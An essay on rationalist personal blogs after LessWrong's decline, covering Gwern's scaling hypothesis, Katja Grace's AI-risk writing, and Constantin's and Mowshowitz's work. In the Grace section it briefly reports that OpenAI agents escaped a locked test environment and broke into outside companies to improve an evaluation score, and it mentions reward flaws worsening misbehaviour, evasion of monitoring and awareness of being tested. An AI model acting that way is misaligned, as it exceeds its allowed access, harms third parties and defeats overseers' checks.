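# Personal rationalist blogs after LessWrong's decline: six blogs and their authors

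## How LessWrong's writers came to publish on their own sites

LessWrong is a group blog and forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, founded in 2009 by the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The people who met through it and related blogs make up the rationalist community. They try to reason better by studying probability and cognitive bias, and many worry about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. From about 2013, much of the forum's writing moved to members' own sites, a shift the community calls the diaspora. Six of these sites are Gwern.net, Katja Grace's Meteuphoric, Sarah Constantin's Otium, Zvi Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase, Ozy Brennan's Thing of Things and Jacob Falkovich's Putanumonit.

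### The forum and its manner

According to LessWrong's history page, Yudkowsky started a mailing list around 2001, grew frustrated with how its members reasoned, and withdrew to work on AI safety. When that work went more slowly than hoped, Yudkowsky decided to teach the reasoning skills it required so that others could take it up. In November 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing a group blog, Overcoming Bias. *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) describes its theme as moving one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In February 2009, Yudkowsky seeded LessWrong with the Overcoming Bias posts known as the Sequences, and the older site became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong ran on a copy of Reddit's code. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes added up to each author's score, or karma. Activity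 peaked between 2011 and 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at its highest.

The posts were long, with arguments laid out step by step. In *Rat Traps* (2024), the critic Sheon Han remembers walls of text broken up by hand-drawn memes and charts, and a fondness for tidy taxonomies and for naming things. Some of the names lasted, including "inferential distance", the number of steps between what a speaker takes for granted and what the listener already accepts, and "ugh field", the aversion that builds up around a task with unpleasant associations.

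Writers also put numbers on their beliefs. Rationalists call changing such a number in response to evidence "updating", and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for it. The new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives a claim a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) and then meets evidence three times likelier if the claim is true should move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. Rationalists also test whether they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance should turn out to be true. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* (2016) reports on a later community survey that asked respondents how likely their own answers were to be right.

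A related habit is to begin a post with an epistemic status, a note saying how confident the author is and why. *Belief*, a page on Issa Rice's personal site, explains that this lets a writer publish interesting but half-developed ideas while letting readers know not to rely on them.

### Why the writers left

By the end of 2015, LessWrong's own users were discussing whether to shut it down. The user Vaniver gathered their complaints in *LessWrong 2.0* (2015). One user had counted only seven people who had earned more than 100 karma points in the previous thirty days. Scott Alexander, once among the site's most popular authors, described those who remained as "some kind of pack of unquiet spirits" haunting a house the founders had abandoned.

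Vaniver's first explanation was that LessWrong had done its job, like a booster rocket that lifts its payload and drops away. Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now had funding and publicity and no longer needed a forum to win them. The second explanation was that there was only so much to say about rationality, at least in 2012, and once people had said it, nobody was sure what belonged on the site. Writers had to choose between sections called Main, Discussion and Open Thread, and had to guess whether effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence to find where money and effort do the most good, was on topic. So people wrote less, fewer visitors came, and the remaining writers had less reason to post.

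LessWrong's history page has a similar account with more about people's lives. Around 2013 the community in the San Francisco Bay Area was growing, and other projects competed for its members' time. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was developing its training mostly offline. Prominent writers left for blogs where they could find their own voice without asking whether a post fell within LessWrong's bounds. One commenter under Vaniver's post wrote that, living among rationalists, they could raise any idea with a roommate or at a party, and saw little point in writing an essay that strangers would say was in the wrong section.

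Vaniver suspected that Alexander's new blog, Slate Star Codex, drew mainstream attention because outsiders could link to one person's site more safely than to a forum full of other people's eccentricities. LessWrong also discouraged political argument, and a commenter under a later post recalled that Alexander had named this rule as one reason for starting Slate Star Codex around 2013. In a comment on Reddit, Alexander himself emphasized Yudkowsky's role. He said Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy, but when anyone else tried, the site read like a random bulletin board and posting there became slightly embarrassing.

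These accounts are all insiders' recollections, and they overlap, but the order of events offers some help in separating the causes. The core writers stopped posting around 2013, while the site didn't reach its low point until 2016 and 2017. Muddled sections and a neglected codebase therefore probably did more to keep new writers from replacing them than to drive them out. Uncertainty about which topics belonged on the site seems to have done both.

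### Where the readers went

The best evidence on the readers comes from a survey that a user called Ingres ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and described in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). Alexander had written most of the long questionnaire. Ingres opened it to the whole diaspora, and a self-selected group of 3,083 people responded. According to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, no earlier LessWrong survey had drawn more than 1,636. Ingres took the increase as a sign that the community had moved rather than shrunk.

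Of those who answered the question, 84.6% had not commented on LessWrong that year, but 54.4% had never registered an account and so could not have commented in any year. That share had risen from about 35% in the 2014 survey.

| Blog | Regular readers | Read it sometimes | Had never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 63.7% | 14.7% | 10.1% |
| Thing of Things | 21.2% | 11.7% | 38.5% |
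| LessWrong | 13.4% | 36.1% | 0.7% |
| Gwern.net | 6.8% | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Slate Star Codex was by far the largest of the new blogs, with nearly five times as many regular readers as LessWrong, the forum its author had left. Half the survey respondents still visited LessWrong, most of them only occasionally.

These percentages are rough, because only about 1,700 to 1,800 people answered each question and any blog that advertised the survey would have sent its own readers to it. Ingres included an invented blog to catch careless or boastful answers, and only about 2% claimed to read it even rarely, so lying can't account for much of the reported readership. The list of blogs is a bigger limitation, because Ingres based it on a personal sense of what the community read, with some suggestions from acquaintances. It left out Meteuphoric, Otium, Don't Worry About the Vase and Putanumonit, so the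 survey can't be used to compare their readership with the others'.

Ingres also asked what people wanted from a successor to LessWrong. On AI, 31.1% wanted less, 12.6% wanted more, and the rest were satisfied with the current amount. Readers had followed the writers away from LessWrong, and Ingres found in the written answers that content was what would bring them back.

### Beside LessWrong and after it

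Some of the personal sites predate the exodus from LessWrong. Katja Grace was posting about anthropic reasoning and human behaviour on Meteuphoric by 2010, and Gwern.net, a collection of long research essays by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, dates from about the same time. Both ran alongside LessWrong through its best years. Gwern never meant to keep a blog. In *About This Website*, Gwern complains that most blog posts are written for a few people on a weekday and then forgotten, and mentions LessWrong in passing as one of several places to store a stray fact.

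The other four came later, as the forum emptied, and can be said to have replaced it. Sarah Constantin was writing Otium, which reviews scientific and medical research, by 2014. Ozy Brennan's Thing of Things, on ethics, gender and social norms, was running by 2015. That year Zvi Mowshowitz started Don't Worry About the Vase, on games, decisions and institutions, and Jacob Falkovich started Putanumonit, which applies arithmetic to ordinary life. *List of Blogs*, a community directory by Star and others that was last updated on a large scale in May 2017, includes all six under four headings, from "Applied Rationality" to "Social Justice and Leftwing Politics".

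Some people thought the community lost too much when its writers moved to their own sites. Anna Salamon of CFAR made this case in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016). Salamon granted that good writing was still appearing, but said that five rationalists in a room could no longer assume they had all read the same posts. Writers also had no single place where they could count on a reply, or where others would notice if a later post ignored their evidence. Salamon argued that without such a place, people produce a series of non sequiturs instead of building on one another's arguments. Salamon thought the stakes were high because the community hoped to help humanity survive, and saw AI safety as a large part of that.

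A year earlier, Vaniver had leaned towards keeping LessWrong as an archive and embracing the diaspora, but ended up helping with the rescue. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site and rebuilt it from scratch, giving LessWrong its first full-time developers. They opened a public test version on 20 September and planned a vote among established users. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) warned that LessWrong would probably become an archive if the vote went against the new design. The new version took over in March 2018.

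Habryka's design partly satisfied both camps. A new post appeared first on its author's own page, which worked much like a personal blog. It reached the front page only if a moderator or high-karma user promoted it, and high-karma users' votes counted for more. This suited crossposting, in which a writer publishes the same text on a personal blog and on LessWrong. The writer keeps their own archive, name and audience, and the rest of the community can find the discussion in the LessWrong comments. Grace, Constantin, Mowshowitz and Falkovich have all crossposted. Activity on LessWrong recovered and has held steady since, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site.

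Alexander closed Slate Star Codex in 2020 and reopened it in 2021 as Astral Codex Ten on Substack, which sends posts as email newsletters and lets readers pay for them. Mowshowitz, Brennan and Constantin also publish there now. Newsletters reach subscribers regardless of forum votes, so these writers depend on LessWrong less than its authors did in 2011.

### A critic of the genre

By 2024 many writers were imitating the style that had once distinguished a few bloggers. Han, a programmer and essayist who had enjoyed the rationalist blogs since 2015, complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that they had become "a sclerotic genre". Han thought words such as "updating", "legibility" and "Bayesian" had lost their force through repetition, and blamed the people who parroted them more than the people who had introduced them. Han's main example was the epistemic status note, which was fresh when Slate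 Star Codex used it but which fans had since overused. Han thinks that people rarely change their minds on evidence alone, and that they notice a familiar truth again only when it is put in unfamiliar words. A writer who uses only the community's phrases will therefore fail to persuade anybody outside it, and may stop thinking about what the phrases mean.

Han also argues that bloggers cite one another, the Sequences, Slate Star Codex and a few books already admired in Silicon Valley. Because they have no editors, Han says, they explain Bayes' theorem repeatedly and write overlong posts. Han's main example is a dialogue by Yudkowsky of about 7,700 words, on which the top comment picked out one paragraph that summarised most of it.

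Han judges a whole blogosphere on thin evidence, two recent posts by Yudkowsky. Han recommends *Asterisk* as the antidote, and admits in a footnote to having been paid by the magazine, though not for the recommendation. But Han credits the community with book reviews that could be more substantial than those in mainstream outlets, and with grasping early how serious COVID-19 would be. Han thinks its members are at their best on neglected subjects such as container logistics, where a patient amateur who knows some statistics can add something.

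The charge of inwardness is the best supported, because readers had already made it themselves. In the 2016 survey, 70.9% wanted a successor to LessWrong to pay more attention to outside sources, and narrow scholarship was the most common complaint in the written answers about the site's philosophy at its peak. It is also the hardest fault to fix, because what Han calls a citation circle is close to what Salamon wanted back, a body of posts that everyone could be assumed to have read. A group that builds on its own earlier arguments will cite itself a good deal, and whether that is healthy depends on how often somebody brings in something from outside.

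Alexander had answered an older form of the criticism in the Slate Star Codex post *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017). Critics had long accused rationalists of scorning academia and ignoring emotion and art. Alexander replied that such attacks mix basic mistakes with fair points that rationalists had already made against earlier versions of themselves. This defends the community's capacity for self-criticism but doesn't answer Han's points about prose and editing. Alexander was less defensive a year later in *The Craft And The Codex* (2018). Alexander wrote that AI alignment had grown into a scientific field and effective altruism had money and professional staff, but that many people felt the community had made the least progress on the art of rationality itself.

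## Gwern.net and Katja Grace's Meteuphoric

Gwern Branwen and Katja Grace both wrote about advanced AI well before most people took it seriously. Branwen gathers evidence and commits to a forecast, often a bold one. Grace more often takes an argument that the rationalist community already accepts and checks whether its steps are sound.

### Pages that change for years

Branwen treats an essay as something to maintain. A page may begin as notes, gain data and references for a decade, and never reach a final version. Readers can't judge from a date how far along such a page is, so Branwen gives each one a status, such as "notes" or "finished", and a confidence label on a fixed scale from "certain" to "impossible". This is a stricter form of the epistemic status note, since every page uses the same few terms and readers can compare pages.

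Branwen also leaves old mistakes visible. In the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT's release proved this wrong within months. Branwen kept the prediction and added a note calling it "the most important wrong prediction".

Branwen also runs self-experiments. One of the best known tests microdosing, which means taking LSD in amounts too small to cause hallucinations. Enthusiasts say it improves mood and creativity. In 2012 Branwen prepared identical-looking doses of LSD in water and of plain water, took them in random order without knowing which was which, and recorded mood, productivity and sleep. The data showed no clear benefit. Blinding matters because people who expect to feel sharper often report that they do. But with one subject and a few months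 of data, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and it couldn't show how other people would respond. Balázs Szigeti and colleagues later had 191 volunteers blind themselves in a similar way for *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (2021). Volunteers who microdosed reported improvements, but those on placebos improved about as much.

### Why advisers give way to agents

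Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be made safe by building it as a tool instead of an agent. A tool AI would work out the best action and explain it to a person, much as Google Maps displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent would carry out the action itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Branwen gave two reasons why AIs wouldn't stay limited to the role of tools.

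One is economic. A person who must approve every action slows the system down, and this delay matters more as the rest of the system gets faster. If a human supervisor takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed. Supervision may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Branwen writes that from about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including errors as simple as clicking on the wrong thing.

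Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system better at learning. A program looking for the point on a scale where "safe" turns into "unsafe" needs about a hundred randomly chosen examples to locate it to within 1%. If the program can choose its examples, it needs only about seven, because it can test the middle of the remaining range each time. The same logic applies to choosing how long to think about a question or what to look up. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which is a tool's task, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also just give advice, so with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should never do worse than a tool.

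Branwen's reading list includes a dissent, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win out economically anyway. For a while the evidence on learning also seemed to favour tools, since GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, got its abilities from predicting a fixed body of text. But people soon used it as more than a tool. In an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen recalls that users had it controlling web browsers almost as soon as OpenAI gave them access.

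### The scaling hypothesis

That essay is mainly about why GPT-3 worked. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general intelligence emerges when developers train simple neural networks with enough computation and data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI used an old design and trained the model only to predict the next piece of text, yet GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

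Branwen had expected the gains from size to shrink at around 100 billion parameters, and they didn't. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had shown earlier in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as computation grows. Branwen used the version fitted to GPT-3:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 10%, so a thousandfold increase would bring it to about 1.24.

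Branwen argues that predicting text well enough requires intelligence. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, each gain is tiny and hard to achieve. Using "she" for someone called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the error. People need about 0.7 bits, and Branwen argues that the model's remaining errors are failures of understanding, such as describing dead people as alive or ice cream as melting in a freezer. A small network can memorise some sums, but with enough examples, learning to do arithmetic becomes the most efficient way to predict the answers.

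Branwen admits that the idea of producing intelligence by training a model to predict text had long felt like a magic trick to him. It might have needed more text than exists, or impossibly large models. GPT-3 made those obstacles seem less likely, but nobody could predict which abilities the next drop in loss would bring.

Most laboratories didn't share OpenAI's view. By Branwen's account, DeepMind held a weaker hypothesis, that researchers had to find the right algorithm for each part of a mind before scaling the parts up. Google Brain was too focused on products to make an expensive bet. Some readers of the essay also doubted its conclusion. A LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, granted that bigger models would be useful but predicted that they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't.

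### How the hypothesis has fared

The sceptical forecast failed, and so did Branwen's expectation that few organisations would change course. Branwen's 2022 review lists large models from both DeepMind and Google Brain, and a later note describes how Google merged the two to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Branwen had also suggested that developers would scale up GPT-3 by 100 to 1,000 times. A training run of 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for the most advanced models, uses about 320 times as many operations as GPT-3's.

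Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, provided a harder test in December 2026 by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A commenter under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that, since this is only true of "most" models, the largest may have used more.

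The post also gives reason to doubt that loss measures intelligence well. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it when its attempts succeed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks.

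| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. This fits Branwen's essay on tools and agents rather well. He had said that deciding how long to compute was one of the actions that would make a system smarter, and o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement to reason at length before answering.

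It is less clear how much the dominance of algorithms counts against scaling. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the split may differ at the frontier. Some algorithms also bring most of their benefit only at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates that the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. A laboratory that never scaled up would have seen little of that benefit. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because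 experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Branwen was right that large networks trained on plain text would keep gaining abilities, and about which laboratory's strategy would succeed. The claim that intelligence is "just" simple networks made larger has held up less well. Branwen expected better methods to make training cheaper but treated them as a bonus in the essay, whereas by 2026 they accounted for most of the progress.

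### Grace's filter

Grace's best-known early post, *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (2010), builds on an idea from Robin Hanson of Overcoming Bias. Space looks empty, so almost no planets can have produced a civilisation that lasted and spread. Something must prevent such civilisations, and Hanson called it the Great Filter. It may lie behind humanity, if life or intelligence hardly ever arises, or ahead, if civilisations like ours nearly always fail.

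Grace adds a premise from anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact of one's own existence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that a person should favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in their situation it implies. The absence of visible alien civilisations fixes the total strength of the filter. Suppose that one planet in a million produces a lasting civilisation. If the whole filter is behind us, one planet in a million reaches our stage, and it survives. If much of the filter is ahead, perhaps a thousand in a million reach our stage and 999 of them fail. The second hypothesis implies a thousand times as many observers like us, so someone who began with even odds should end at a thousand to one in its favour. Our existence therefore suggests that most of the filter is still ahead.

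The usual objection is to SIA itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines two physical theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA could tell physicists not to bother testing them, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Many people find that absurd. But the main alternative, which has people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers who ever exist, leads to its own doomsday argument, which SIA had seemed to avoid.

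The argument doesn't imply that AI will be what destroys us. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010), Grace pointed out that an AI that killed its makers and spread through space would be as visible as they would have been, so it can't explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations.

### Waiting for the alarm

Grace later moved from Meteuphoric to a new blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, and co-founded AI Impacts, a project that researches how AI will develop. Her essay *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) is about groups that see danger and do nothing. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

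Yudkowsky had used the experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He took it to show that people stay put because they fear looking foolish, and that an alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He argued that no such signal would come for AGI, so people would go on waiting.

Grace thinks this gives alarms too much credit. People often ignore real alarms, and they often leave without one because they see flames, somebody tells them to go, or one person gets up first. Groups can be more or less stuck, and many small things can free them. This makes the problem more tractable than Yudkowsky suggested, since anyone worried about AI can be the first to act. However, the experiment can't show how much of the paralysis came from embarrassment. The students may have taken the actors' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, in which case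 courage matters less than good information.

### Holes in the case for catastrophe

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace's most discussed essay on AI, examines a three-step argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). First, if people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably pursue goals. Second, the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to achieve them.

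On the first step, Grace distinguishes two meanings of "agent". Businesses will want systems that get things done, as Branwen argued, but they may not want systems that maximise one consistent goal at any cost, which the frightening scenarios require. On the second, Grace notes that an image generator can learn to draw human faces without anybody telling it to include noses, so AI may learn human values closely enough too. The common reply is that drawing a typical face is easy compared with what a powerful optimiser does, which is to search for whatever scores highest by its learned standard. Small errors in the standard do the most damage in that kind of search.

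Grace also argues that the case for AI risk proves too much. Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and don't exactly share human values, yet they haven't destroyed the world. This seems to be one of her weaker points, because a corporation relies on human employees to think and can't copy itself overnight. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), thought that stating the case slightly differently would fix most of the gaps.

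Events since then bear on the first two steps. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A narrow, short-term goal was enough to cause a break-in, though Grace was right that systems can be useful without grand ambitions. Kaplan warns that one badly designed reward among the thousands of environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning can worsen a model's misbehaviour.

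### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences. Grace and colleagues published the first round as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 round as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked the researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how likely various long-run outcomes were.

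| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines outdoing workers at every task | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The forecast date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

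The answers depend heavily on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116, nearly seventy years later than when they asked about every task. No theory of technology explains a gap that size, so the dates are better evidence of how unsettled researchers are than they are forecasts. Only about 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and they answered before reasoning models such as o1 arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these models.

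### Slowing down, in 2022 and 2026

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Grace asked why people who feared AI so rarely considered building it more slowly. Grace argues that societies can stop a valuable technology. They have held back human cloning, nuclear power and much medical research, and the first researchers to splice DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. Grace also doubts that AI is an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the winner's own AI might kill everyone, winning could be worse than holding back. Slowing down needn't require a world treaty, since researchers can decline to work on the riskiest projects and companies can wait.

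Three and a half years later, many people building AI signed something similar, an open letter of 28 July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier". Within a day it had more than 1,200 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter, as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, asks the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

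The letter calls for less than Grace did, only the means to slow down later, without specifying when to use them. It also emphasizes government action, whereas Grace had emphasized what individuals and companies could do without waiting for governments. But Grace was writing to persuade worried people that slowing down was a respectable topic, and by 2026 that argument had largely succeeded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, said after the July break-ins that the company might have to pace development.

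Deciding what to limit is harder. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without crossing it. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and that companies could easily make their loss look worse. Such a limit could also push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, but Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest was also the most aware that it might be in a test.

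Kaplan would track loss alongside finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitoring and their share of AI research, and would place outside evaluators inside the companies. According to 凤凰网, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. This is close to what Grace had asked for in 2022, that a company choose to wait before any government required it to.

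## Sarah Constantin's Otium and Zvi Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase

Sarah Constantin and Zvi Mowshowitz both worked at MetaMed, a company that searched the medical literature on behalf of individual patients. Constantin, who has a doctorate in mathematics, was on the founding team. Mowshowitz, a former trader and champion player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, was chief executive. According to *MetaMed*, a post introducing the company to LessWrong's readers, its reports started at $5,000. The company was partly inspired by a woman who lost a fingertip and was told at the hospital that nothing could be done. She read research papers until she found someone whose experimental therapy let her grow the fingertip back.

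MetaMed closed in 2015, and Constantin and Mowshowitz explained its failure differently. Mowshowitz thought the trouble lay in what customers wanted, and recalls in *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing* that well over a hundred people said they believed the company could find information that might save their lives. Most of them bought nothing, and most of the rest haggled for a project too small for their problem. The staff handled more than forty cases before they realised that clients judged a report by whether it looked expensive. One client showed them the kind of report the client had hoped for, a colourful packet that was out of date and lacked the information the client needed. MetaMed began putting grey-haired doctors in front of clients and spending more effort on layout so that people would accept the research. Mowshowitz fears that a business under this kind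 of pressure eventually sells only the presentation, without the research.

Constantin later put more of the blame on the product. MetaMed had worked on several different problems under the name "personalised medicine", and some of them offered little to sell. Researchers seldom knew enough about a patient's genes to choose a better treatment, and doctors made fewer obvious mistakes than the founders had expected. The company did better at finding treatments that clinics ignored despite good evidence, such as mirror therapy for pain in a missing limb, which uses a reflection to make the limb seem present. Constantin wished the company had concentrated on rare genetic diseases, and regretted that she had been too embarrassed about her lack of medical training to approach experts.

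Mowshowitz explicitly sets aside whether MetaMed had the information it offered. If Constantin is right, it often had less than its staff hoped, and some of the people who turned it down chose sensibly. Out of politeness, some may also have told a persistent salesman that they believed him.

### Constantin on the Berkeley community

Constantin asked a similar question about the rationalists themselves in *The Craft Is Not the Community* (August 2017). She wrote that a group's real culture is what it rewards and punishes, whatever its slogans. By that standard, the core value of the rationalists in Berkeley, California, was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". She liked this. Her friends lived on her street, and the group had set up shared houses and was starting to organise mutual aid. But she thought the group was bad at projects aimed at the outside world, such as businesses, research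 and activism. She suggested that members make a home together and do their ambitious work elsewhere, by other people's rules.

Mowshowitz accepted Constantin's description and was appalled by it. In his reply, *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017), he complained that Berkeley had drawn the best people out of rationalist groups in other cities and then taught them to live pleasantly. He wanted the community to keep high standards and honour those who tried to save the world. But he lived in New York, and left it to people in Berkeley to judge whether the description was accurate.

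John Salvatier, a programmer studying creative thinking, thought Constantin had left out intellectual work. The two held a public "double crux", a conversation in which people try to find the exact point their disagreement depends on. Constantin describes the conversation in *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*. She objected that Salvatier had held many conversations and run many informal experiments but written nothing up, so an outsider couldn't tell whether he had found anything. He answered that the loose thinking before the formal work matters most, and she came to agree, partly because her own good work had always come in bursts.

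Constantin and Salvatier never agreed on whether the community's attempts to improve thinking were getting anywhere. Constantin wanted tests she could repeat, though they didn't have to be peer-reviewed. She would have accepted a programmer's timings of two programs if the code was published. Salvatier was confident of progress, but Constantin still hadn't seen results of that kind. A year later, Scott Alexander reported that many people thought the art of rationality had advanced least, which suggests that her doubt was common.

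### Performance trends in 2017

Constantin brought the same interest in measurable results to AI. In *Performance Trends in AI* (January 2017), Constantin asked whether deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, had raised performance above its earlier trend or whether scores had improved only because of more hardware. Constantin found that the answer varied by field.

| Field | Evidence by January 2017 | Jump from deep learning? |
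|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Approaching or passing human accuracy | Yes, in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | 6.3% of words wrong on recorded phone calls | Yes, in 2011 |
| Chess | A deep learning engine at the level of the late 1990s | No |
| Go | AlphaGo far ahead, using much more hardware and data | Not clearly |
| Translation | People preferred Google's neural version, but automatic scores were ambiguous | Unclear |
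| Other language tasks | Steady gains, some of the best from other methods | No |

For Go, Constantin used Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means that the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. AlphaGo needed exponentially more hardware for roughly equal gains in rating, so she saw no sign that its method had avoided the usual need for ever more computing power. She also watched a program that had learned to play the arcade game Breakout. It had discovered the clever trick of tunnelling through the bricks to hit them from behind, but its jerky paddle movements suggested that it had not learned how a ball bounces. She wondered whether deep learning would work well for sights and sounds but poorly for concepts and principles. She found no evidence that the algorithms of the time would lead to AGI in the near future.

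The post now opens with a correction. Constantin had written that progress in image recognition was slowing, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as it gets close. Going from 98% to 99% adds only one point but halves the errors, as does going from 80% to 90%. On a logarithmic scale of errors, image recognition had improved steadily from 2010 to 2016, with an extra jump in 2012.

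Her doubts about games and language were soon proved wrong. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines. GPT-3 and its successors turned language from the weakest case for deep learning into the strongest. The idea that such systems might be unable to reason with principles lasted longer, but it was refuted in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, listed the proof among the things he had missed on holiday.

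Constantin was careful about what she concluded from her charts. She wrote that recent progress gave no reason to think deep learning was already general, but that whether it could become general was perhaps a theoretical question. The Transformer appeared five months later, and nobody could have predicted what it would do by extrapolating from older methods.

### Constantin's change of mind

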